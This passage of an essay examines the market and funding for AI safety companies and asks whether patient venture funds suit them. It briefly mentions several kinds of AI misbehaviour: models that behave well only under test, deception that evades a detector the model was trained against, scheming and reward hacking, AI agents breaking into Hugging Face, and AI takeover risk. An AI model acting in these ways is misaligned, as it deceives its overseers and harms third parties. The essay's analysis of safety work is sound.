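| Audit | gives outsiders an independent verdict | mostly donors | Transluce |
| Insurance | pays for damage an AI system causes | companies that sell AI agents | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) |

Promptfoo's product is a typical testing tool. According to the research firm Sacra, a developer installs it and writes a file describing what to check. The tool then sends the AI application ordinary and hostile inputs and records its responses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it looks for data leaks, unsafe actions, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in text the AI reads).

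A test can only find failures that happen during the test. Suppose an application leaks customer data in one of every thousand attacks. If the attacks are independent, a test with 500 attacks has a 39% chance of exposing the leak (1 − 0.999^500), and one with 3,000 has a 95% chance. These figures hold only if the AI behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that could recognise tests and behave well during them might pass any number of them.

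Monitoring continues after release. Geordie, for example, sells security and governance software for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Fortune (2026) reported that Geordie's founders came from the established security companies Darktrace and Snyk.

Interpretability researchers try to find out why a model behaves as it does. Goodfire says its staff pioneered advances such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts the thousands of numbers that one layer of a model produces into a short list of active features, some of which match recognisable concepts. If one feature were reliably active when the model deceived someone, a developer could watch for that feature. Goodfire does not appear to have published its revenue, so it is hard to tell how much of its work customers pay for.

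AIUC's customers are companies that sell AI agents and want to reassure the businesses that buy them. Its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, and AIUC claims the backing of established insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

Insurance can create demand for the other tools. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $5 million in damage, an expected annual loss of $100,000. If testing and repairs halve that chance, the insurer can lower the premium by up to $50,000, which gives the customer a financial reason to pay for the tests. This incentive disappears for damage above the policy's limit. If an AI system caused $10 billion in damage, a $50 million policy would cover 0.5% of it, and the premium would reflect only that part.

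### Which buyers want safety

Security protects an AI system from attackers, and compliance lets its owner show that the system follows the rules. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, including people who never bought or used it. A bank will pay to stop its chatbot from leaking account details, because the bank would bear much of the cost of a leak. But it has little reason to pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developers. Van den Heuvel and Popp found similarly weak demand in clean energy.

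Promptfoo's customers seem to fit this pattern. When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying the company, it said businesses needed "evaluation, security, and compliance" as they put AI agents to work, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026). More than a quarter of the Fortune 500 were already using Promptfoo's tools. Some may have used only the free open-source version, so this figure measures interest rather than sales.

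A tool bought for security can still make AI safer. For example, one that blocks prompt injection prevents attackers from taking over an agent. Such tools help much less if the danger comes from a misaligned model.

The large AI developers are the most likely customers for safety itself, since they would get much of the blame if one of their models caused a disaster. Irregular (2025), which tests how models could be used in cyberattacks, said that it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and had millions of dollars in annual revenue, two years after it started as Pattern Labs.

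OpenAI described some of this outside testing in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Before releasing its o3 model, OpenAI gave early access to the American and British governments' AI institutes and to three private groups. METR measured how well the model could act on its own, Pattern Labs tested its hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI said it had sometimes paid private consultants, but that payment never depended on what they found.

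Accidents can create demand quickly. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

But there are few developers of this size. If ten of them each spent $5 million a year on one kind of test, the market would be worth $50 million a year. A company with half of that market would have a respectable business, but probably not the very large exit that a venture fund depends on. It could earn more by adapting its test for thousands of ordinary businesses, whose main concern is security.

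### Money raised and time to sale

The table shows how quickly six of these businesses have grown. It uses the latest published figures for each, some of which are more than a year old.

| Company | Founded | Money raised | Latest valuation, round or sale | Time from founding to sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiddler | 2018 | $30 million in its Series C alone | Series C round | not sold |
| Irregular | 2023 | $80 million | round announced September 2025 | not sold |
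| Promptfoo | 2024 | about $23 million | sale to OpenAI, announced March 2026 | about two years |
| Goodfire | 2024 | about $209 million | $1.25 billion, February 2026 | not sold |
| AIUC | 2024 | $15 million | $57 million, July 2025 | not sold |
| Geordie | by 2025 | $36.5 million | round announced May 2026 | not sold |

SiliconANGLE's *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models* (2025) gives Irregular's founding year, and Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company* gives AIUC's valuation. Goodfire's funding total comes from Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire*, a machine-written profile, but the rounds it lists add up to nearly the same amount.

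Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI was fast, though perhaps not very profitable. Neither company disclosed the price. Sacra reports that investors put in $18.4 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $85.5 million, which would have given them about 21.5% of the company. PitchBook later valued it at about $119 million, according to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*. If OpenAI paid that much and every share received the same price, those investors collected about $25.6 million after eight months. That is an IRR of 64%, but only 1.4 times their money. The investors who put $5 million into the seed round in July 2024 presumably did better, because they took more risk and paid less per share.

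The Information reported that OpenAI had explored a much larger purchase, of Goodfire for more than $5 billion, four times its February valuation. *OpenAI erwog laut Bericht den Kauf von Goodfire* (Seyfferth, 2026) covered the report for German readers on 16 November. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a purchase, so Goodfire's investors have some indication of what their shares might sell for but no money from a sale.

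Larger security and networking companies have also bought AI security start-ups. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and in 2025 Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, Check Point bought Lakera and F5 bought CalypsoAI. The four start-ups were about three to seven years old when their buyers announced the deals, so all of them would have fitted easily within the life of a ten-year fund. Clean-energy start-ups had no comparable group of buyers.

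The funding in the table is small by BEV's standards. It totals about $394 million, less than Antora raised in its July 2026 round. A testing company mostly needs engineers and computing time, and it can give customers an early version of its product while it works on the next one.

Interpretability is more expensive, and its costs rise with the size of the models. In February 2026, Goodfire described collecting activations, a model's internal numbers, from a model with a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, loading that model takes about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. This computing power still costs far less than a factory, but the expense helps explain why Goodfire has raised about nine times as much as Promptfoo.

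The table leaves out failures, because start-ups that close after a seed round rarely get press coverage, while companies that raise $80 million announce it. Estimating the odds of success would require following every company from its first major round, as Gaddy et al. did for clean energy. Most of the companies in the table are also too young to judge. Five are about three years old or younger and may still be spending the money from their last round.

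### Tools that have users but few paying customers

Tests for deception in today's models already have users. In July 2026 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage and compared it with earlier models, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. Apollo also has a grant to build monitors that detect scheming from an agent's outward behaviour alone. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists this project among 11 that together received more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. A grant of that size might pay two or three researchers for a year, but it is weak evidence that customers would buy the finished monitor.

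On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside groups, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would begin assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the groups will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

Transluce, a non-profit, is taking no payment for its part in a pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI covers only computing, devices and a temporary workspace, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. They can read models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

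OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce controls the rest of the report and will say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

An evaluator is more credible if it refuses payment from the developers it assesses, but someone else then has to pay its staff. A non-profit can rely on donors, but a venture-backed company would eventually have to charge those developers or find other customers. The more it depended on the developers' money, the more pressure it would face to please them.

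The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that outside evaluation has ended up helping AI companies. Its author wants to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI and sees evaluation as the safety community's flagship project. The concern is reasonable where a developer can advertise an outside test and ignore its results, but less convincing where the results are public, since critics can use them too.

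Methods for detecting deception in future systems have an even weaker market. Transluce can read the reasoning that today's models write out, but a more advanced system might reason without writing it out, and its developer would need a different tool. Nobody can yet show that such a tool works, because no such system exists to test it on. A start-up developing one could spend years on research before it had evidence comparable to a drug trial's results to show a buyer.

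### What became of Promptfoo's and Goodfire's safety work

OpenAI said that after the sale it would build Promptfoo's testing technology into OpenAI Frontier, its platform for managing business agents, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. OpenAI also promised to keep the tool open source under its existing licence and to support current customers. Michael D'Angelo, a Promptfoo co-founder, wrote that the team would help make testing and security review "a built-in part of how teams ship AI agents".

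This could bring the tests to many more companies than Promptfoo would have reached alone. But a business using them to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival's would now rely on a test that OpenAI controls. The open-source licence offers some protection, because outsiders can inspect the code or maintain their own version, though somebody would have to pay for that work. Frontier's customers are businesses, so its staff will probably concentrate on the risks businesses worry about.

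Goodfire changed direction without being sold. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, its February 2026 announcement of a $150 million round, describes opening the "black box" of a model to understand and edit it. Longterm Wiki calls this a pivot towards using interpretability in training, which Goodfire calls "intentional design". "Pivot" may be too strong, since Goodfire's announcement of its previous round already mentioned new ways to use AI models as well as to understand them.

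Longterm Wiki also reports a debate among safety researchers about whether the new work undermines interpretability as an independent check. Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it whenever a deception detector gives a low reading. The model could earn the reward by becoming honest or by deceiving people in a way the detector misses, and the developer could not tell from a low reading which had happened. Keeping a second detector out of training would reduce this problem, but a company that makes its money designing models has less reason to pay for one.

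Goodfire now has potential conflicts of interest. It is assessing OpenAI from the inside soon after OpenAI considered buying it, and one of its investors is Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which could help if OpenAI and Goodfire apply them strictly.

### Audits required by law

Laws that require audits may supply some of the missing buyers. Illinois passed the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

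Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research team, has been preparing for such audits at AVERI, which launched in January 2026. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI's founding framework has 47 co-authors and defines four levels of assurance for audits.

A legal requirement makes demand more predictable, which should help a start-up raise money. It also brings in customers who mainly want to comply and may choose the cheapest audit that satisfies the regulator. The law's effect on safety will therefore depend on how thorough an audit it demands. The market will be small at first, since the law covers only large developers. Auditors that took investment from one of those developers could have trouble showing their independence.

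### Investors who already back this work for safety reasons

Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm, invests only in what it calls AI assurance. It launched its first fund in 2024 and is now raising a second, Fund II. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, has committed $2.5 million to Fund II. The fund's total size and term do not appear to be public. Its first three investments were Apollo Research; Alien Labs, which verifies the identities of people and AI agents; and Workshop Labs, which develops private AI systems for sensitive data. Juniper also invested in Goodfire's February 2026 funding round.

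"Assurance" is a broad category. In MATS's *Juniper Ventures*, a page inviting would-be founders to a research training program, Juniper lists energy, hardware and networking alongside audits, guardrails and interpretability. This breadth gives its managers more chances to find a profitable company, but it also means outsiders cannot assume all the money goes to reducing the risks from advanced AI.

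Mike McCormick left venture capital and founded Halcyon in 2023. Halcyon combines a non-profit with a venture fund, so it can give grants to projects that will never make a profit and buy shares in ones that might. McCormick told Shaughnessy (2025), in *Mike McCormick*, that the non-profit came first. According to Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, McCormick says Halcyon helped start more than 20 organisations in two years and helped them raise over $300 million in further funding. That figure is open to the same doubts as BEV's ten-to-one ratio.

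Other safety-minded investors write small cheques. Lionheart Ventures invests between $100,000 and $5 million at a time and usually follows another investor's lead, according to F4 Fund's *Lionheart Ventures*. It invests in both AI and mental health technology, including psychedelic medicine. Its largest cheque would have covered about 3% of Goodfire's $150 million round.

Geoff Ralston's Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund invests $100,000 in each start-up and provides weekly advice and introductions to larger investors. In return, it receives the right to shares in a later round, at a price based on a company value of no more than $10 million. If that round values the company at $20 million, the fund still gets its shares at the $10 million price, so it would own about 1% of the company, worth $200,000, before the new shares diluted its stake.

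Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, set up a venture fund, Mozilla Ventures, in 2022 with an initial $35 million for early-stage companies. Mozilla Ventures puts Mozilla's total reserves at roughly $1.4 billion, which Mozilla is using to support "mission driven" organisations. The reserves are larger than BEV's first fund, but they have to pay for much more than AI start-ups.

Apollo's grant came from the AI Safety Fund, whose donors include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes the fund as an initiative of more than $10 million, supported by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations. The fund makes grants, so its donors do not expect their money back.

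Most of the money in the larger rounds has come from investors with no special commitment to safety. Sequoia and Redpoint led Irregular's $80 million round, Insight Partners led Promptfoo's Series A, and B Capital led Goodfire's $150 million round. None of the safety-minded investors described here appears to have announced a twenty-year fund.

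## Whether patient money suits AI safety tools

Nobody appears to have publicly proposed a BEV for AI safety. The closest thing is probably the essay *There should be more alignment-driven startups*, which describes start-ups as an underused way to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The essay also expresses hope that safety-minded investors will think further ahead than ordinary venture firms.

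Two of BEV's investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, already fund AI safety through grants. They have supplied most of the $7 billion given away by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. In November 2025 Coefficient gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. A patient venture fund for AI safety would have to do something that such grants cannot.

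### Five conditions

BEV's approach makes most sense where five conditions hold. Climate technology met most of them, and AI safety tools meet few.

| Condition | Climate technology | AI safety tools |
|---|---|---|
| Slow technical development | yes, often decades | no for most testing and monitoring, perhaps for detecting deception in future models |
| Heavy capital needs | yes, often $100 million or more for a first plant | no factories, but high pay and computing costs |
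| A measurable goal | yes, tons of greenhouse gas | no common unit |
| A product that can win on price | in some markets, once costs fall | often for security, rarely for safety itself |
| Profit that rises with impact | mostly, if the product replaces a polluting one | only if buyers want the tools that reduce risk most |

To explain why climate technology needed patience, Breakthrough Energy contrasted it with Windows, which Microsoft shipped about 26 months after hiring its first programmer for the job. Most safety tools are closer to Windows than to a fusion plant in how long they take to develop. The exception is research on controlling systems much more capable than today's. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to Patel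 (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Christiano hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves during a burst of very rapid progress. That would leave little role for a company that needs fifteen years, even though the problem seems suited to patient investors.

The main cost of safety work is people, so waiting years for customers can be expensive even for a company that builds nothing physical. Barnes writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that hiring is the main constraint on METR, the testing group she founded, and that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes hiring harder. If a start-up employed 30 researchers at $500,000 each, waiting ten years for customers would cost it $150 million, and it would have no factory to sell or borrow against.

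Price is a bigger obstacle. Clean cement can replace the ordinary cement that builders already buy, but AI developers can often choose not to buy a safety tool at all. Suppose a tool costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents $20 million of expected harm, of which only $500,000 would have fallen on the developer. The developer won't buy it, even though the harm it prevents is twenty times its price. A law that made the developer liable for more of the harm could change that. Without one, somebody would have to subsidise the tool permanently, which BEV's rules forbid.

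Supporters of safety companies accept much of this. BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI risks, calls markets "terrible at pricing safety" in *AI safety needs startups*. Geoff Ralston, who runs a fund for safety start-ups, argues that safety and profit need not conflict, but he also says in *How profits can drive AI safety* that some of the challenges demand public investment.

The link between profit and impact is weaker too. A ton of clean cement cuts emissions whether or not its buyer cares about the climate, while a safety test helps only if it is strict and the developer acts on the result. If one auditor passes 95% of systems and another passes 60%, developers may well prefer the lenient one, which would then grow faster despite being less useful. Safety companies also can't charge bystanders for preventing an AI accident. In *Don't default to nonprofit*, Carol makes a strong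 case for such companies but admits that they earn money only from benefits they can withhold from people who don't pay.

### A half-gigaton threshold for safety

BEV's threshold is about 1% of yearly emissions, so a matching rule would ask for a conceivable path to removing 1% of the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe. One could estimate a tool's effect like this:

share of risk removed = share of the risk that comes from this type of failure × share of AI systems covered × share of failures caught × share of warnings that developers act on

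An optimist assessing a monitor that detects deception might estimate that 40% of the risk comes from deceptive models, half of the relevant systems would use the monitor, it would catch 30% of cases, and developers would act on half the warnings. That removes 3% of the risk, so the company passes. A more cautious analyst might put the same four figures at 20%, 25%, 10% and 20%, in which case the monitor removes 0.1% of the risk and the company fails.

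These estimates differ by a factor of 30, and there is no equivalent of a pilot plant to narrow the range. Every input is a guess about systems that mostly don't exist yet. The catch rate is especially uncertain, because a deceptive model might hide the behaviour a test is meant to measure.

Risk reductions also can't be added together the way tons of avoided emissions can. Two monitors that each catch 30% of failures together catch 51% if their misses are unrelated, but only 30% if they catch the same failures.

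Coverage can also mislead, because the developers who use a tool may account for little of the risk. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 0.2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and one careless developer has an 8% chance. A tool that halves the risk at the nine careful developers removes only about 9% of the total risk. If all ten were equally risky, it would remove 45%. The careless developer is probably also the least likely to buy the tool.

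A safety tool can increase total risk. If it makes each use of an AI system 30% less dangerous, and the developer responds by using the system 50% more, total risk rises by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). People disagree about whether this happens in practice. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety needs startups* doubts that access to alignment research is what lets AI companies justify racing each other, and thinks money and national security explain more of the racing.

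A safety fund might do better to screen tools with a question than with a number. Before investing in fusion, BEV wrote a technical report of more than 100 pages on whether fusion would matter if it worked and whether it could be economically feasible, according to Breakthrough Energy's *Patient Capital Lazy Capital*. BEV could share the report openly with other investors. A safety fund could ask whether a tool would prevent a catastrophic type of failure if it worked as designed and every major developer used it. By that standard, a deception detector would qualify but a filter against rude chatbot replies would not.

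This would screen out small ideas but not false ones, so the fund would also need evidence that the tool works. For example, outside researchers could train hidden faults into models and count how many the tool finds. A tool that scored well might still miss faults that nobody planted. Publishing such reports might be useful even without a fund. By Breakthrough Energy's own account, nearly a dozen major investors called its work transformative in their decision to invest in fusion.

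### What patient owners could do

Patient investors could keep a company alive until its customers arrive. An auditor might have few clients before Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, and an impatient owner might sell it or push it into other work. BlueDot argues that the product has to come before the mandate: "If companies can purchase safety, then governments can mandate safety." This is plausible because legislators are unlikely to require a test that nobody can perform. However, an ordinary fund that opens in 2027 can already wait until 2037, so a twenty-year fund's extra decade matters only if the rules arrive later than that.

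Patient investors could also refuse an early sale like Promptfoo's to OpenAI, since the buyer may steer the tool towards its own needs. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a start-up and an AI developer offers $1 billion for the whole company. Refusing means giving up $200 million. The managers owe their limited partners a good return, so they can justify refusing only if they expect a higher price later, or if the limited partners agreed beforehand to put safety ahead of profit. A long fund life gives the managers time to wait for a higher price, but it doesn't commit the limited partners to putting safety first. The other shareholders may also outvote the fund, which holds only 20% of the shares.

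Finally, they could let a company give away something valuable. Volvo gave up market share by releasing its patent on the three-point seatbelt, and BlueDot cites an estimate that this saved a million lives. A safety company could similarly publish a method for detecting deception instead of selling it. Few safety companies have been that committed so far, and another comment in the LessWrong discussion says they have a "very bad track record" of sticking to their principles.

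BlueDot expects many safety start-ups to drift into making AI more capable. It argues that this drift can be healthy, because a lack of customers may show that the original idea was bad. That argument holds for a monitoring product that companies try and abandon, but not for a public good, which may have no customers however useful it is.

Supporters of safety companies mostly value speed over patience. BlueDot thinks there may be less than a decade to prepare for transformative AI and favours companies because they can grow quickly. It suggests getting a product to market even six months sooner could make a large difference. Carol points out that companies can learn from customers within days, while donors usually give feedback every three to 12 months. Apollo Research and Elicit both started as non-profits and later created companies, which they said would be easier to expand.

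Carol also compares the two structures financially. At a tax rate of 37%, tax relief can make a donated dollar go 59% further. But if becoming a company gives an organization an added 10% chance of growing tenfold, its expected size rises by 90% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9). The conclusion depends on the 10%, which is invented, and on the larger company still doing the work its founders cared about. In any case, an ordinary venture fund could pay for that growth.

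### What grants can already pay for

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR to investigate. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the infrastructure for this work "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". He sees it as a public good that donors should fund until governments are ready to regulate.

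This is good evidence that grants can build an organisation a developer will turn to in a crisis. A venture fund would have struggled to do the same, because an investigator needs to be free to publish findings its client dislikes and may have nothing to sell between crises.

*Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, by a career adviser, recommends trying a non-profit first. It argues that donors distort an organisation's aims only slightly, because they also want to improve the world, while customers distort them "massively". This difference is large for research that benefits everyone, but probably smaller for a tool like Apollo's scheming monitor, which a worried developer might want for the same reasons a donor would.

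There may soon be much more money for grants. Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares and donors spend a tenth of their assets each year. Each year's addition would be more than ten times BEV's total committed capital, though AI safety would get only part of it. In a comment under Carol's essay, an employee of the grant-maker Longview, speaking personally, says the extra money should fix many of the problems that push founders towards venture capital. Carol is less sure, and suspects that fear of funding bad projects holds grant-makers back more than a shortage of money does, in which case more money would not make them faster.

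### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Much of the new money would come from the companies the tools are meant to check. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation, that would be about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The pledges are not legally binding.

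Suppose a donor holds $100 million of shares in an AI company and considers paying $1 million for an audit. If the audit has a 10% chance of exposing a flaw that would cut the share price by 20%, the donor's expected loss on the shares is $2 million. The audit's total expected cost to this donor is $3 million, three times what it would cost somebody without shares. A donor who has pledged 80% of the shares to charity would bear only a fifth of the loss, but could still conclude that a high share price is good because it pays for more charity.

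This can affect which work gets funded even if donors don't conspire. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic's employees share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest, and may therefore favour similar projects. The essay concedes that they hold diverse views, and that employees of drug companies often give to groups critical of the industry. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, goes much further, saying that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests and refuses to fund her group for that reason. Berger told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." A funder can have honest reasons to reject a campaign for a pause, so the refusal alone is weak evidence for Elmore's claim.

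Evaluators differ on whether to take money from AI companies and their staff. METR told Transformer that it takes none from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Barnes writes that METR will accept donations from other AI company employees, within limits, as long as these make up less than half its funding. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies. Transformer found no published policy on such donations at several other non-profits. Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient.

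The amount of money available could also fall. The Next Web argues that if AI shares fell, budgets for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for auditing grew stronger. This would hold if the shares fell because an AI system had caused a disaster, and safety organisations would then lose funding when they needed it most. The argument would be weaker if the shares fell because AI progress had stalled, since there would be less danger to audit.

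A patient fund could make these conflicts worse. A donor has little control after giving a grant, but a fund owns shares, often sits on the board and may vote on whether to sell the company. If the fund's limited partners also owned shares in the likely buyer, they would gain from a low price. Such ties were mostly helpful in climate technology, because a steelmaker and a clean-steel start-up both want clean steel to become cheaper. But when an AI developer invests in its own auditor, their interests conflict whenever the audit goes badly. A safety fund could reduce the problem by publishing the names of its limited partners, limiting how much of its money comes from AI fortunes and barring conflicted investors from decisions about sales.

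### Two different deadlines

Breakthrough Energy describes a "big invisible countdown clock" facing climate investors, yet BEV chose a twenty-year horizon. This is defensible because each year of delay does limited harm to the climate. If a technology that cuts emissions by the same amount every year starts in 2036 instead of 2026, it loses ten of the 24 years before 2050. It still makes 58% of the cuts it would have made by then, and it goes on cutting emissions afterwards. A safety tool, however, might be worth nothing if it arrives after people have lost control of AI.

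Some prominent researchers think very capable AI is close. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI to reach human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), within two to three years.

In a Toronto lecture in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the American military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Speaking as a private citizen, he later put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He puts the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies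 take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*).

To see what such forecasts would mean for a fund, suppose a new tool can affect how advanced AI turns out only during a decisive period, which has a chance *p* of ending each year. The period could end in a takeover, or because people had made AI safe in some other way. A tool that delivers its benefit in year *t* then keeps, on average, (1 − *p*)^*t* of its value.

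| Yearly chance *p* | Basis | Value kept in year 3 | Year 10 | Year 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | assumption of slow change | 91% | 74% | 58% |
| 10% | Christiano's takeover risk for the next year | 73% | 35% | 15% |
| 15% | assumption of faster change | 61% | 20% | 5% |
| 21% | a 50% risk spread evenly over three years | 50% | 10% | 2% |
| 33% | Christiano's chance of superintelligence within a year | 30% | 2% | under 0.1% |

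If *p* is 15%, a tool that is ready in year ten has to do 3.1 times as much good as one ready in year three to be equally valuable. If *p* is 3%, it has to do only 1.2 times as much. An investor's estimate of *p* therefore matters far more than small differences between two companies.

The forecasts are not direct estimates of *p*. AGI might arrive without ending the decisive period, and monitoring tools could be most useful just after it arrives. A takeover is only one way for the period to end, so Christiano's 10% could be too low an estimate of *p* even if he is right about the takeover risk.

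The formula also assumes that the danger stays constant. If *p* were 21% for three years and then fell to 3% because the most dangerous period had passed, a tool that arrived in year ten would keep 40% of its value, compared with 10% if *p* stayed at 21%. Uncertainty about *p* also raises the expected value of slow tools. Someone who thinks 3% and 15% are equally likely should average the values kept under each rate, which gives 47% in year ten. Averaging the rates first and using 9% would give only 39%.

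Recent forecasts have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. AI experts and the general public both underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and the progress they expected in six months would typically have taken six to 18. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years is too optimistic by the same proportion, AGI would arrive in two to nine years. This extrapolation goes well beyond Todd's evidence, but even nine years is within the life of an ordinary venture fund.

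A twenty-year fund could still back tools that will be ready quickly. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, and Constantin reports that Christiano thinks the fixes could take six to 12 months. A security tool ready within a year would keep at least 85% of its value if *p* is 15%. But a fund that backed only such tools would have little use for its second decade, and its investors might still pay fees for those years.

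The deadline also matters to investors who care only about money. Suppose a takeover would wipe out their investment and has a 10% chance of happening each year. To average 7% a year, they need to earn nearly 19% a year if no takeover happens (1.07 ÷ 0.9). Over eighteen years, their investment would have to grow to 22.5 times its original value, compared with 3.4 times without that risk.

### Other ways to supply the money

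A twenty-year fund is only one possible design, and each of the alternatives suits a different kind of tool.

| Design | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty-year fund | companies that depend on slow science or distant rules | late payoffs lose most of their value if *p* is high |
| Ordinary fund with mission terms | tools that sell for security but also make AI safer | the terms may not hold under pressure |
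| Evergreen fund | a steady supply of small investments | reinvested money arrives late |
| Grants | urgent research and public goods | dependence on a few donors |
| Advance purchase commitment | tools that a buyer can specify and test | someone must write a test that is hard to cheat |

An ordinary fund could write its mission into its contracts, for example by requiring any buyer to keep selling a tool to the buyer's rivals. Weiss (2026) studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* and is sceptical of such arrangements. Outsiders with formal control may still give way to whoever supplies the money or computing power, because the company would otherwise fail. A safety company has the same weakness if a developer can cut off its access to models. Weiss also thinks unusual structures may scare away capital and staff. Many small safety companies have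 chosen a milder structure, the public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Carol says this structure does little to enforce the mission but gives directors some protection from investors.

Capping investors' profits can backfire by encouraging them to sell early. Suppose a start-up can sell itself now for three times what its investors paid, or stay independent with a 50% chance of being worth ten times what they paid and a 50% chance of failing. Without a cap, investors would expect an average of five times their money from waiting, so they might refuse the sale. If a cap limits them to three times, waiting is worth only 1.5 times on average, and they will sell. Weiss argues more generally that capped investors have less reason to give up money today for a later gain, including one from stricter safety standards.

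An evergreen fund has no end date, so it never has to sell its investments. If one recovers 60 cents of each dollar invested every five years and reinvests it, each original dollar eventually pays for $2.50 of work, compared with $1 from a grant. The later work counts for less if the decisive period may be over by then. At a *p* of 3%, the total is worth $2.06 of immediate work, and at 15% only $1.36. For a donor who expects fast change, a grant is therefore better if it achieves at least 1.4 times as much per dollar. No evergreen fund devoted to AI safety appears to exist. *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a directory for founders, lists Metaplanet, through which Jaan Tallinn both invests in technology with long-run benefits and makes grants.

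Another proposal would take money from AI developers without letting them choose their assessors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general-purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" and suggests that the leading companies pay into a common fund. An assessor would depend less on any one company's goodwill, but the companies as a group would still be paying. If contributions were voluntary, a developer could stop contributing after a harsh report.

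An advance purchase commitment comes closest to fixing the shortage of buyers. A funder promises to buy a product that meets a set standard, and pays only if somebody makes one. In the discussion of Carol's essay, a writer from Manifund, a charitable funding platform, proposes that large donors act as the final buyers for AI safety work. The proposal is modelled on Frontier, a group led by the payments company Stripe that buys carbon removal, and Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines. Ordinary investors would fund the research in the hope that the donors would pay them for the results. The writer admits that judging what a project has achieved "is very not trivial".

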